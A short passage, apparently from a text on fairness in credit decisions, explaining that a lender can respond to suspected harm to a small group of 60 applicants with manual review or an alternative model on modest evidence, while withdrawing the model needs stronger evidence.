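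For such a group, the lender can take a less drastic step instead of waiting for better evidence. It loses little by reviewing refusals by hand or looking for an equally accurate model if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, so a modest probability of harm is enough to justify either step. Withdrawing the model needs stronger evidence, and for a group of 60 that evidence may have to come from outside the lender's own data.
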